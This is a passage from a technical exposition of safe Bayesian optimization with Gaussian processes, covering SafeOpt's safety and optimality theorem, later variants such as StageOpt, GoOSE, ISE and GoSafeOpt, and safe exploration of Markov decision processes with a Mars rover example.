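with β and γ taken at round t*. Here |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of inputs reachable with perfect knowledge of f, and C₁ = 8 / log(1 + σ⁻²), where σ² is the noise variance in the GP formulas. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, both of the following hold together:

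- f(xₜ) ≥ h for every round t ≥ 1;
- f(x̂ₜ) ≥ f*_ε − ε for every round t ≥ t*.

Every trial is safe, and from round t* onward the recommended setting is within ε of the reachable optimum. The algorithm does not use ε, so a user can choose it afterwards or use it in a stopping rule. Sui and colleagues suggest stopping when no interval in Gₜ ∪ Mₜ is wider than ε.

### Why the theorem holds

Sui and colleagues outline the argument in their paper. In 2016, Berkenkamp and colleagues followed the same outline and wrote out the argument lemma by lemma for a version with several constraints.

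The proof uses probability only once, to show that all the confidence intervals contain f at every input in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. If they do, safety and near-optimality follow by deduction, so both hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

Safety follows by induction on the safe set. The seeds are safe by assumption. If x′ enters Sₜ, then some x in Sₜ₋₁ satisfies lₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h. The true score f(x) is at least lₜ(x), and f can fall by at most L · d(x, x′) between x and x′, so

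f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ lₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

SafeOpt never measures outside Sₜ, so every trial is safe. This part of the proof doesn't use the expanders, the potential maximizers or the choice of the widest interval, so any other rule that picks its trials from Sₜ would be equally safe.

The proof that the search gets somewhere divides the run into stages, in each of which the safe set stays the same. Within a stage the upper limits fall and the lower limits rise, so Gₜ and Mₜ can only lose members. SafeOpt always measures the widest interval among them, and that greatest width therefore keeps shrinking. Suppose it has fallen to ε. If Sₜ does not yet contain all of R̄_ε(S₀), some uncertified x is one reachable step away from a safe z, which means that

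f(z) − ε − L · d(z, x) ≥ h.

The upper limit at z is at least f(z), so z passes the expander test. The interval at z is then at most ε wide, so its lower limit is at least f(z) − ε. By the inequality above, this certifies x, and the safe set grows. The safe set stops growing only once SafeOpt has certified everything in R̄_ε(S₀).

Once the safe set has stopped growing, let x* be the best input in it. The upper limit at x* is at least f(x*), and no safe input has a lower limit above f(x*), so x* is always a potential maximizer. Its interval is therefore also at most ε wide, and its lower limit is at least f(x*) − ε. The recommended input x̂ has the highest lower limit of any safe input, so f(x̂) ≥ f(x*) − ε. Since the safe set contains R̄_ε(S₀), f(x*) is at least the reachable optimum.

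It remains to count rounds. The width at the measured input is at most 2√β · σₜ₋₁(xₜ), so its square is at most 4βσₜ₋₁²(xₜ). Suppose the prior variance is at most 1. Then a variance s² satisfies

s² ≤ log(1 + s²/σ²) / log(1 + 1/σ²),

because the logarithm is concave. Half of log(1 + s²/σ²) is exactly what a reading adds to the information gain, and the total over all readings cannot exceed γ. The squared widths therefore add up to at most

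4β · 2γ / log(1 + σ⁻²) = C₁βγ.

The widths never increase during a stage, so the last width w in a stage of n rounds satisfies n · w² ≤ C₁βγ. The width therefore falls to ε after at most C₁βγ/ε² rounds.

Each new stage adds at least one input to the safe set. As long as the intervals are valid, Sₜ stays within R̄₀(S₀), because every step the algorithm certifies as safe would also be certified if f were known exactly. The safe set can therefore expand at most |R̄₀(S₀)| times, and the theorem allows one more stage of the same length for the end of the search. Multiplying the number of stages by their length gives the condition on t*.

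### Limits of the theorem

When the inputs lie on a line, a single unsafe input is enough to cut SafeOpt off from a better setting beyond it, because a safe input that certified the better setting would also certify every input in between, including the unsafe one. If the grid in the example continued past 1.0 to a peak of 3, SafeOpt would stop at 0.8 and recommend a setting with a score near 1.9. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2022) describe safe exploration methods as generally limited to local optima for similar reasons. SafeOpt can still cross a dip in f to reach a higher peak, as long as the scores in the dip stay far enough above h to allow certified steps.

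The theorem also gives no useful guarantee of speed. On a finite set t* always exists. Sui and colleagues note that γ is at most |D| · log(1 + t|D|/σ²) for a prior variance of 1, so β and γ grow only like powers of log t, and t eventually outgrows their product. But t* can be very large. In the example, with ε = 0.1 and σ² = 1, C₁ is 11.5 and the right-hand side of the condition is about 11,500. With the previous section's values of γ = 5 and β = 494,000, t* is more than 28 billion trials for a grid of 11 points. Replacing √β with 5.6, the multiplier from the 2017 formula, still gives about 1.8 million. Both figures are too low because they leave out the growth of β and γ with t.

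Real searches are much shorter, partly because the proof uses worst-case assumptions. It assumes that each expansion adds only one input, whereas the first expansion in the example took the safe set from one input to five. It also assumes that every stage needs as many rounds as learning from scratch, although readings from earlier stages remain useful. The width-based stopping rule avoids these assumptions because it depends on the intervals in the actual run.

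ε appears twice in the near-optimality claim. It is the permitted shortfall from the optimum, and it also determines how far the benchmark set extends. A large ε makes the promise easier to keep on both counts. In the example, a step from the seed to its nearest neighbours needs a margin of 0.5 + ε. With ε above 1.05, the seed's score of 1.55 is no longer enough, and the benchmark set contains only the seed itself. The theorem is then true but says nothing of interest.

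The theorem covers only safety and the quality of the final answer. Trials during the search can all score just above h, and unlike the analysis of GP-UCB, the theorem does not bound the total reward. If L, B or another input to the theorem is wrong, neither guarantee applies.

### Certifying safety without a Lipschitz constant

SafeOpt's safe set ignores part of what the GP provides. The GP gives a lower limit at every input in D, including those that no certified step has reached yet, and a lower limit above h is already evidence of safety. Sui and colleagues remark that the algorithm can use this evidence too. An input x′ then enters the safe set if some x in Sₜ₋₁ satisfies

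max { lₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′), lₜ(x′) } ≥ h.

If L is infinite, the first term is useless for every x′ other than x itself, and only the GP's own lower limit remains.

How much this matters depends on L. In the two-measurement example of the first section, with a multiplier of 2 and h = 0, the lower limit is 0.79 at x = 0 and 0.44 at x = 0.5. With L = 5, the measurement at 0 certifies inputs up to 0.16 away, which does not include 0.5. The measurement at x = 1 doesn't help, because its lower limit is only about 0.30. With L = 1, the measurement at 0 certifies inputs up to 0.79 away, which does include 0.5. The GP interval certifies 0.5 for any L, so the combined rule is less sensitive to a bad choice of L. In the seven-point table above, the Lipschitz rule certifies 0.8, but the GP interval there, [−1.0, 1.4], does not.

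Under the combined rule, a version of Theorem 1 still holds, but |D| replaces |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1 in the bound on t*. An input can now be certified safe from its own confidence interval, without a chain of certified steps leading to it. The safe set may then grow beyond R̄₀(S₀), and only the number of candidates limits how many times it can expand. The bound is much worse when the reachable region is a small part of a large grid. Sui and colleagues still expect the combined rule to do better in some applications, because it expands more aggressively.

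Setting L to infinity also means that no input counts as an expander under the original formula, because uₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) falls below any threshold. The search would then stop trying to expand the safe set. When Berkenkamp and colleagues removed L for the drone, they defined expanders by a hypothetical measurement instead. For each safe input x, they add a noise-free reading equal to the upper limit at x, recompute the GP, and count how many new inputs would have a lower limit above h. If there are any, x is an expander.

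For example, with a squared exponential kernel of lengthscale 1, a noise variance of 0.01, a multiplier of 2, h = 0 and one reading of 1.0 at x = 0, the GP certifies inputs up to 0.46 away as safe. At x = 0.4 the interval is about 0.12 to 1.70. An imagined reading of 1.70 there would extend the certified range on that side to a little over 1.5, so 0.4 is an expander. Checking for expanders this way is slow because each imagined reading requires a new set of GP predictions. Berkenkamp and colleagues reduce the work by checking only the safe inputs that are not already potential maximizers. SafeOpt measures only the most uncertain candidate, so it doesn't need a complete list of expanders.

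They removed L because it is one more number to tune, and the kernel already expresses how fast the function should vary. In the 2016 paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that the version without L keeps the safety guarantee, because if all the intervals are valid, an input whose lower limit is above h is safe. They add that it is difficult to prove that this version explores the whole reachable set, so the second half of Theorem 1 is missing. They also drop the intersection of intervals, so the safe set can shrink after a poor reading.

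Fiedler and colleagues report that this version has become particularly popular in robotics. They leave it out of their study because, they argue, a known Lipschitz bound is extra knowledge that the algorithm should use.

### The 2015 experiments

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB and with Safe-UCB, their name for the GP-UCB rule restricted to certified inputs.

For the first test, they drew 100 random functions from a zero-mean GP with a squared exponential kernel, on a 50 × 50 grid over the unit square. For each function, they picked 100 random starting points above the threshold and ran SafeOpt and Safe-UCB for 100 rounds from each, for a total of 10,000 runs per algorithm. They estimated L from the slopes of several functions drawn from the same GP. They measured success by the gap between the reachable optimum f*₀ and the best score measured so far.

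In this test, Safe-UCB found worse settings than SafeOpt on average because it sometimes neglected edge points, such as 0.8 in the worked example. GP-UCB reached a negative gap because it also searches outside the reachable set, where it can find better settings. But it also ran a number of unsafe trials, which were very unlikely under the other two rules.

Sui and colleagues drew the functions in this test at random from the GP prior, as in the Bayesian reading, and present the test as a check of the theory under ideal conditions. It does not quite check Theorem 1, which concerns a fixed function with a known norm bound. The multiplier probably did not come from the theorem either. Fiedler and colleagues point out that the 2015 paper does not report the exact settings, and they infer from its descriptions that it used some heuristic.

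The film test used MovieLens-100k, a public set of ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people. Sui and colleagues set some users aside for training and used their ratings to describe each film and each user by 20 numbers. The model predicts a rating by multiplying the film's numbers by the user's, entry by entry, and adding the products. They then fitted a normal distribution to the training users' numbers and used it as the prior for a new user's numbers. This makes the new user's ratings a GP with a linear kernel. The algorithms could recommend only films that the user had rated, and each ran for 300 rounds.

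Ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5, so all three algorithms soon found a top-rated film, and the gap to the optimum could not distinguish them. Sui and colleagues instead measured the share of reachable films each algorithm had tried before it first recommended one below the threshold. GP-UCB made such a recommendation considerably sooner than the others. When the runs continued after a violation, GP-UCB almost always tried every reachable film, but its ratings were lower on average and more spread out. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB very rarely made unsafe recommendations, and SafeOpt reached slightly more films than Safe-UCB.

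In the spinal stimulation test, four numbers describe the positions of the two electrodes, cathode and anode, in each configuration, and the score is the electrical activity in the rat's leg muscles. Sui and colleagues used a squared exponential kernel with a separate lengthscale for each number and ran each algorithm for up to 300 rounds. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB explored a large part of the reachable set, and their average scores were very close and clearly higher than GP-UCB's.

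Because both real-data tests replayed recordings, the algorithms could choose only what someone had already tried, and the spinal test had only 126 configurations for 300 rounds. Sui and colleagues also fitted the kernel for the spinal test to experimental data from the same 351 stimulations, whereas a doctor starting with a new patient would have to choose it in advance. The tests do show that a certified safe set greatly reduces how often a search breaks the threshold. They are weaker evidence for the expanders, because Safe-UCB, which has none, did almost as well on both sets of recordings. SafeOpt had its clearest advantage over Safe-UCB on the synthetic functions.

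## Separate constraints, many dimensions and disconnected safe regions

In the 2015 tests and the first drone flights, one function served as both the goal and the constraint. Berkenkamp and colleagues reasoned that an unstable controller scores much worse than a stable one if the flight lasts long enough, so a threshold on the score would probably rule out unstable gains. This did not hold in the later run that ended in a crash. SafeOpt-MC (for multiple constraints), from the 2016 paper by Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, separates the goal from the safety constraints.

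### A separate model for each constraint

The task is now to maximise f(x) while keeping each of n unknown safety functions gᵢ(x) at or above its threshold hᵢ. For the drone, f can be the tracking score, and a safety function can be 0.5 radians per second minus the flight's highest angular velocity, with a threshold of zero. Each flight gives a noisy reading of both.

SafeOpt-MC joins these functions into a single function F with one more input, where F(x, 0) is the goal and F(x, i) is the i-th safety function. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) uses the same construction and assumes a norm bound for F as a whole, so one multiplier gives valid intervals for the goal and the constraint together. A user who prefers separate GPs with separate bounds has to divide δ among them, because their chances of failure add up. With the 2017 formula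 and the earlier values of B = 1, γ = 5, δ = 0.01 and R = 1, five constraints raise the multiplier only from 5.6 to 5.9.

The safe set now has to satisfy every constraint:

Sₜ = all x′ in D such that, for every i, some x in Sₜ₋₁ has lᵢ(x) − Lᵢ · d(x, x′) ≥ hᵢ.

An input can be certified as safe by using a different safe input for each constraint. Suppose both thresholds are 0, both Lipschitz constants are 1, and the safe inputs A and B lie on either side of x′, each at a distance of 1. The lower limits for g₁ and g₂ are 1.5 and 0.5 at A, and 0.5 and 1.5 at B. It follows from the limit at A that g₁ is at least 0.5 at x′, and from the limit at B that g₂ is too. Both constraints therefore hold at x′, although neither A nor B would be enough to certify it alone.

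The definition of an expander should allow for this, but published versions differ. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) counts an input as an expander if a favourable reading there would settle at least one constraint at some uncertified input. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) requires the one input to settle all of them. Suppose the interval at A is still [0.8, 2.0] for g₁ and [0.1, 0.9] for g₂. More readings at A could raise the lower limit for g₁ to the 1.0 that x′ needs. Under the stricter definition, A is not an expander because g₂ there is too low to settle the other constraint, so the search may never take those readings. The reachable set in the 2018 theorem lets different inputs settle different constraints, so the looser definition fits that set better when there are several constraints.

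SafeOpt-MC also accepts context variables, conditions such as wind or payload that affect the result but that the experimenter does not choose. The GP takes the context as a further input, and the kernel describes how similar two contexts are. Suppose a setting gave a reading of 1.0 in calm air, with a noise variance of 0.01, a multiplier of 2 and a threshold of 0. If the kernel value between calm air and a light breeze is 0.95, the lower limit for the same setting in the breeze is 0.29, and the experimenter can use it at once. If the kernel value is 0.8, the lower limit is −0.42, and the experimenter needs new evidence before using the setting in the breeze. The safety of the transfer therefore depends on how well the user has judged the similarity between contexts.

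### Spending fewer trials at the edge of the safe set

SafeOpt measures whichever expander or potential maximizer has the widest interval. When the goal and the constraints are different quantities, this means comparing widths in different units. If the goal is a grip force with an interval 20 newtons wide and the constraint is a temperature with an interval half a degree wide, SafeOpt always treats the force interval as wider, even when uncertainty about the temperature is what limits the search.

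StageOpt, an algorithm Sui and colleagues proposed in 2018, avoids the comparison by splitting the run into two stages. The expansion stage measures the expander with the widest interval for any safety function, regardless of f. Once all those widths are below a tolerance ε, or after a fixed number of trials, the optimization stage applies the GP-UCB rule to the GP for f, choosing only among inputs in Sₜ.

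All trials come from the certified set in both stages, so the safety proof is unchanged. The theory does not show that StageOpt is faster than SafeOpt. For the 11-point grid of the previous section, with γ = 5 and a multiplier of 5.6, the expansion stage has the same bound as SafeOpt, 1.8 million trials. The optimization stage adds about 500,000 trials to come within 0.1 of the best value.

The evidence for StageOpt's speed is experimental. Sui and colleagues drew 30 random combinations of goal and safety functions on a 25 × 25 grid and ran StageOpt and SafeOpt for 100 trials from each of 10 safe starting points. StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and reached good settings sooner, though the two performed similarly in the simplest case, with one safety function. The safety functions had a tenth of the goal function's amplitude, the kind of mismatch StageOpt is meant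 for.

Splitting the run also lets the user replace GP-UCB in the optimization stage with a method that learns from comparisons. This is useful because patients often find it easier to say which of two treatments works better than to score either one. Sui and colleagues used an algorithm of this kind to choose stimulation patterns on a 32-channel electrode for a patient with tetraplegia who was relearning to grip. In 564 trials over ten weeks, the algorithm chose no unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 its patterns clearly outperformed the physicians' best choice. This is a much harder test than replaying recordings from rats, but it involved only one patient, and the model assumes that the patient's response does not change over time. If ten weeks of training improved the patient's grip, some of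 the late gain would have come from the training.

StageOpt still maps the entire safe region before it optimizes, including parts where the best setting could not be. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, proposed GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), which certifies only what it needs. It works as an add-on to an ordinary optimizer that has no safety rule. Besides the safe set it keeps an optimistic set, made up of the inputs that certified steps could still reach if every score were at its upper limit less a tolerance ε. It then repeats these steps:

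1. The optimizer names the input in the optimistic set that it would most like to try.
2. If that input is already in the safe set, GoOSE tries it.
3. If not, GoOSE ranks the uncertified inputs by how much they would help on the way to the requested one. It takes the highest-ranked input that some safe input could certify, and measures the safe input with the widest interval among those that could do so.
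4. It goes on measuring until it has certified the requested input or that input has dropped out of the optimistic set. The optimizer then names another.

In the seven-point table of the previous section, SafeOpt measured 0.8 because it had the widest interval. Suppose GP-UCB selects 0.1. With L = 5, the safe inputs that might certify 0.1 are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the widest interval among them is at 0.2, so GoOSE measures there. It tries to expand the safe set on the right only if GP-UCB selects an input beyond 0.8.

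Turchetta and colleagues prove that every trial is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever ranking the user chooses. Their bound on the number of safety measurements has the same form as SafeOpt's, because an optimizer might propose every setting. In their tests on 40 random functions in one dimension and 10 in two, with GP-UCB as the optimizer, GoOSE had a lower average shortfall from the best reachable value than SafeOpt or StageOpt. The advantage was larger in two dimensions, where the safe region has a longer boundary on which trials can be wasted. But they used the same function for the goal and the constraint, which favors GoOSE because scores near the boundary are then always low and the optimizer soon stops proposing settings there. When the goal is a separate function, the best setting may lie at the boundary, and GoOSE would have to explore there too. The tests also used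 a fixed multiplier of 3 and no Lipschitz constant, so they compare the selection rules and not the guarantees.

Information-theoretic safe exploration (ISE) changes what counts as a useful measurement. Bottero, Luis and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, argue that a wide interval is only an indirect sign that a measurement will help to certify something. They ask how much a reading at a safe input x would reduce the uncertainty about whether another input z is safe. The GP gives the probability that z is unsafe, and the entropy of that yes-or-no question measures the uncertainty. It is zero when the answer is certain and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 when it is a coin toss. To make the calculation fast, they approximate the entropy by

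Ĥ(z) = ln 2 · exp(−(μ(z)/σ(z))² / (π ln 2)),

for a threshold of zero. The next trial is then

xₜ = the safe input x for which a reading would, on average, most reduce Ĥ(z) for some z.

For the GP with lengthscale 1, noise variance 0.01 and one reading of 1.0 at x = 0, the probability that z = 1 is unsafe is about 23 percent, and the entropy is 0.53. A reading at x = 0.4, which is certified safe under the GP with a multiplier of 2, would reduce the entropy to 0.27 on average, while a second reading at x = 0 would leave it at 0.53. The rule therefore favours the edge of the safe set without needing a definition of an expander or a Lipschitz constant.

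On 100 random functions in two dimensions, ISE classified at least as much of the domain as safe as StageOpt did with its best Lipschitz constant, L. StageOpt's results varied a lot with L. Bottero and colleagues show why with the function e⁻ˣ + 0.05, which levels off just above the safety threshold of zero on the right. If L is too large, no input there qualifies as an expander and the search stops. If L is too small, nearly every input qualifies, and the search wastes trials on the left, where the function is far above the threshold. On the random functions, ISE was no better than the 2016 expander rule that uses a hypothetical reading at the upper limit, which also needs no L. ISE did better than both methods when the noise level varied across the domain, because it accounts for noisier readings carrying less information.

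The original ISE rule only explores. In 2024, Bottero and colleagues combined it with an existing rule that measures how much a reading would reveal about the best value of the goal. The combined algorithm takes the larger of the two information gains for each safe input, then tries the input where that gain is greatest. Both gains are in the same unit, whatever the units of the goal and the constraint, so the algorithm avoids the problem that led to StageOpt.

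They also prove that this algorithm eventually finds the reachable optimum to any accuracy, the half of the guarantee that versions of SafeOpt without L had lacked. To do so, they had to redefine reachability. An input now counts as reachable if every GP with valid intervals would certify it as safe, step by step from the seed, after learning the constraint to accuracy ε.

### When the grid has too many points

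SafeOpt needs a finite set of candidates, which in practice is usually a grid. The table assumes 50 points on each axis and a computer that makes a million GP predictions per second.

| Input dimensions | Grid points | Time for one pass over the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.0025 seconds |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 6 seconds |
| 6 | 16 billion | 4 hours |
| 10 | about 10¹⁷ | about 3,100 years |

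SafeOpt makes such a pass in every round. A coarser grid does not help much, because certifying the next grid point as safe requires a margin of L times the grid spacing. With five points per axis, ten dimensions still give almost 10 million candidates. If each axis runs from 0 to 1 and L = 5, every step also requires a margin of 1.25. Bottero and colleagues consider methods of this type difficult to use in more than three dimensions.

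Duivenvoorden, Berkenkamp and colleagues proposed a version in 2017 that replaces the grid with a particle swarm. Each particle is a candidate input in the continuous range. At each step, the computer moves it towards the best input it has visited and the best that any particle has visited, judged by a quantity computed from the GP, such as the width of the interval. The particles move only in the model, and the experimenter tries only the best input they find. The safety guarantee still holds if that input's own lower limit is at or above h, because the frequentist multipliers do not depend on a grid. However, the method is no longer guaranteed to come close to the reachable optimum, since a swarm can miss the one small area from which the safe set could grow. Bottero and colleagues also describe the method as having no exploration guarantee.

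LineBO, which Kirschner and colleagues introduced in 2019, searches along one line at a time. It picks a direction through the current point, often at random, solves the one-dimensional problem on that line, and then picks a new direction. A grid of 50 points is enough for each line, whereas a full grid with 50 points per axis would have about 10⁶⁸ points in 40 dimensions. When SafeOpt does the search on each line, every trial lies in a certified set, so the safety guarantee carries over. Kirschner and colleagues used LineBO to tune the beam intensity of the Swiss Free Electron Laser, a particle-accelerator facility, with up to 40 parameters and under operating constraints.

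It is harder to say which regions LineBO can reach. An unsafe stretch blocks progress along any single line, as it does in one dimension, but a later line in another direction may lead around it. LineBO reduces only the computation. The GP still covers all the dimensions, as do the norm bound and the information gain used to set the multiplier.

ISE doesn't need a grid either, but it chooses each trial by searching over x and z together, which means searching over 20 numbers in ten dimensions. Bottero and colleagues ran it directly in five dimensions. In nine and ten dimensions they used LineBO's random lines, and ISE found better safe settings than StageOpt-type methods on a test function with uneven noise. These runs used a multiplier of 2, which Bottero and colleagues say gives safety for each trial but not for the run as a whole.

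### Reaching a separate safe region

None of these methods can cross an unsafe region that completely surrounds the seed set, because they treat each trial as a single event that is either safe or unsafe. But a robot's failure takes time to develop, which leaves time to intervene. GoSafe, an algorithm by Baumann and colleagues, uses this to try settings not yet certified as safe. While the robot runs, the algorithm monitors its state, meaning the positions and velocities that determine how it will move next. If the state nears the limit of what a known safe setting can recover from, the algorithm switches to that setting, called a backup policy.

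To know where a backup will work, GoSafe extends the safe set from settings a to pairs (a, s) of a setting and a starting state. A known safe pair (a, s) certifies another pair (a′, s′) if, for every constraint,

l(a, s) − Lₐ · ‖a − a′‖ − Lₛ · (‖s − s′‖ + μ) ≥ 0,

where Lₐ and Lₛ are Lipschitz constants for settings and states, and μ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest point of a grid over the states.

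GoSafe first runs SafeOpt from the normal starting state. When further SafeOpt trials would gain nothing, it explores certified pairs with other starting states, which gives it more backups. This sometimes connects two safe regions that looked separate from the normal starting state alone. GoSafe tries uncertified settings only after this step, with the backups ready. If one of these trials reveals a new safe region, GoSafe explores it with SafeOpt. Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, which swings from the end of a rotating arm.

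The grid over the states brings back the problem of dimension. A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, so ten grid points for each would give 10¹⁴ states, to be combined with every setting. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) removes this grid. It runs SafeOpt steps from the normal starting state and records every state the robot passes through, along with the setting in use. Each recorded state already has a backup because the system is Markovian, meaning that its future depends only on its present state and the setting in use. A setting that was safe from some state onward once will therefore be safe from that state again.

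A new trial will rarely pass through exactly the recorded states, so the backup needs a margin that covers the distance to the recorded state and how far the robot can move before the next state measurement. Suppose the backup's lower limit is 0.6, the constraint changes by at most 2 per unit of distance between states, and the robot can move at most 0.05 between measurements. The robot must then switch to the backup while it is within 0.25 of the recorded state, because 2 × (0.25 + 0.05) = 0.6.

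Sukhija and colleagues prove that GoSafeOpt is safe with high probability and, under further conditions, finds the best safe setting overall. They tested it on path-following tasks with a seven-jointed arm, where separate safe regions occur, and report considerably better results than with SafeOpt. GoSafe required too much computation to run there. The scalability in their title refers to the number of state variables. GoSafeOpt still chooses from a finite set of settings, and for a continuous range they suggest sampling settings at random, so the method does not solve the grid problem of the previous subsection.

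Both algorithms make assumptions that SafeOpt does not. The experimenter must be able to measure the state throughout a trial and change the setting partway. GoSafeOpt also needs a known limit on how far the state can move between measurements. Sukhija and colleagues say this limit can be hard to estimate and suggest finding a cautious value through controlled experiments with the initial safe setting. If the estimate is too low, the algorithm may not switch settings in time.

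The constraint must also be the worst value of some quantity along the path, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle, so that the whole trial is safe if the parts before and after the switch are both safe. A total does not guarantee this. If a trial may use at most 10 units of energy, and the new setting uses 6 before the switch and the backup uses 6 after it, each part is within the limit but the trial exceeds it. For the drone, a limit on angular velocity is therefore acceptable, but a limit on tracking error summed over the flight is not. Some applications have no usable backup, such as painful electrical stimulation, which has already done its harm by the time anyone can switch it off.

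## Safe exploration when actions change the state of the system

SafeOpt and most of its variants assume that the system returns to the same starting state before every trial. A rover exploring Mars is not reset this way, because it starts each measurement where it finished the last one. It may drive into a crater with a safe floor but walls too steep to climb. Every position it visited satisfied the safety constraint, but it cannot leave the crater without making an unsafe move.

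Moldovan and Abbeel had dealt with this in 2012 by requiring a plan to return, but their method solves a large linear program at every step, which is slow even for small problems. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) simplified the problem in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* by assuming more. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a system in which the next state depends only on the current state s and the action a taken there. They assume that the number of states is finite and that the rule f(s, a) giving the next state is known and deterministic. The only unknown is a safety function r(s), which must stay at or above h in every state the rover visits. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, models r with a GP, as SafeOpt does.

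### Reachable and returnable states

A state now has to pass three tests. It must satisfy the constraint, the rover must be able to get there safely, and it must be able to get back. For the second test, the states reachable from a set S in one step are

R^reach(S) = S together with every s such that s = f(s′, a) for some s′ in S and some action a.

For the third, let S be the states the rover may pass through and T the states it wants to get back to. The states that can return in one step are

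R^ret(S, T) = T together with every s in S such that f(s, a) is in T for some action a.

Applying this operator repeatedly allows return routes of any length inside S.

Take a grid of six squares with these true safety values and h = 0:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | A: 0.4 | B: 0.7 | C: 0.8 |
| Lower row | D: −0.1 | E: 0.4 | F: 0.3 |

The rover can drive in both directions between neighbouring squares, except at the ledge between B and E, where it can drop from B to E but can't climb back. The safety value changes by at most L = 0.5 per square, and the seed set is A and B.

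Suppose measurements at B give a lower limit of 0.6. The Lipschitz rule then certifies every square one step from B, which adds C and E. The rover can enter C because it can drive back to B. E also satisfies the constraint, but its only exits are D and F, and the rover has no evidence that either is safe, so it must stay out of E for now.

The rover drives to C instead and obtains a lower limit of 0.7 there, which certifies F as safe. From F it can return to C, and from E it can return through F. Both squares now pass all three tests, so the rover may drop down the ledge. If F had been unsafe, E would have stayed off limits permanently, even though its own value is well above the threshold. Safe squares surrounded by unsafe ones fail the second test instead, because the rover cannot reach them safely.

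### SafeMDP and the Mars terrain

SafeMDP keeps two sets. Sₜ holds the states that satisfy the constraint according to the confidence intervals, and Ŝₜ holds the states the rover may actually visit:

Sₜ = all s such that lₜ(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h for some s′ in Ŝₜ₋₁;

Ŝₜ = all s in Sₜ that are reachable from Ŝₜ₋₁ in one step and can return to Ŝₜ₋₁ through Sₜ.

Turchetta and colleagues call the states in Ŝₜ safe and ergodic. As in SafeOpt, the method next measures at the expander with the widest interval, here from among those in Ŝₜ. The rover drives there by the shortest safe path. The method does not use potential maximizers, because the aim is only to map the safe region.

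Such a path always exists, provided safe routes connect the seed states to each other. From any state in Ŝₜ, the rover can return safely to the previous set, then to the one before that, and so on until it reaches a seed state. From the seeds, it can travel safely to any other state in Ŝₜ.

SafeMDP's guarantee closely follows SafeOpt's. With probability at least 1 − δ, every state on the rover's path satisfies the constraint, including those it only drives through. With the same probability, SafeMDP eventually certifies everything that any method could certify while knowing r to within ε. The bound on the number of measurements has the same form as SafeOpt's in Theorem 1, and the proof uses the same very large multiplier from 2010. The bound doesn't cover how far the rover drives, and always choosing the most uncertain expander can send it back and forth across the whole safe region.

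For the experiment, Turchetta and colleagues used satellite elevation data for a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. The rover could move in four directions. The real Mars Science Laboratory rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the limit at 25 degrees, so a one-metre step may rise by at most 0.47 metres. Because this constraint applies to moves rather than locations, they inserted an artificial state for each action, which lets the algorithm work unchanged.

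The GP for the terrain height had a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5, a lengthscale of 14.5 metres and a standard deviation of 10 metres. Under this prior, the height difference between neighbouring squares has a standard deviation of about 0.9 metres. Before any measurement, a given step therefore has roughly a 30 percent chance of being too steep under the model, so the rover needs data to establish that nearly every move is safe.

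The rover started on flat ground, with a hill it could not climb on one side and a crater it could not leave on the other. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until it attempted an unsafe move:

- SafeMDP explored over 80 percent of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater.
- Without expanders, the rover was safe but covered only a small part of that area.
- Without the return requirement, it soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target.
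- Without the safety constraint, it drove over the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move.
- With random actions, it also attempted an unsafe move after some exploration.

The comparison is good evidence that the safety and return tests are both necessary, since dropping either one ended the run in a different way. It is weaker evidence for the guarantee, because Turchetta and colleagues tuned the kernel for both safety and good coverage on this terrain and set β to 2 instead of using its theoretical value. The multiplier in their paper is √β, about 1.4 standard deviations, which leaves about an 8 percent chance under the model that a given lower limit is too high. They say that they chose this value to aim for safety in each iteration, not over the whole run.

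### Exploring for a reward or a destination

A rover that maps its whole surroundings before doing anything useful wastes most of its effort. In 2018, Wachi, Sui and colleagues, in *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes*, added a second unknown function, the reward for being in a state, with a GP of its own. Their method sorts states into safe, unsafe and uncertain ones. It then solves two planning problems. The optimistic one counts every uncertain state as safe, and the pessimistic one counts every uncertain state as unsafe. The rover moves to the safe state with the highest value of

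η · (optimistic value) + (1 − η) · (pessimistic value),

where η is between 0 and 1.

Suppose one neighbouring state is worth 10 in both plans. Another is worth 6 if the uncertain ground nearby is unsafe and 16 if it is safe. With η = 0.5 the second state scores 11, so the rover goes there to find out whether the ground is safe. With η = 0.2 it scores 8, so the rover goes to the first state instead. Uncertain ground with no prospect of reward makes no difference to either plan, so the rover has no reason to investigate it.

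On 100 random grids of 30 by 30 squares, this rule collected 0.774 of the reward available to an agent that knew both functions, compared with 0.740 for Moldovan and Abbeel's method and 0.701 for SafeMDP. The runs varied so much that the first of these gaps could easily be chance. The Mars simulations give a larger difference:

| Method | Reward, 40 × 30 m area | Reward, Holden Crater region |
|---|---|---|
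| Wachi and colleagues | 36 | 67 |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | 29 | 45 |
| SafeMDP | 5 | 0 |
| Safety known in advance | 48 | 78 |
| Safety and reward known | 63 | 458 |

SafeMDP does badly because it isn't designed to maximize reward. The last two rows show that knowing in advance which ground was safe at Holden Crater would have raised the reward only from 67 to 78, so nearly all of the loss came from not knowing where the reward was.

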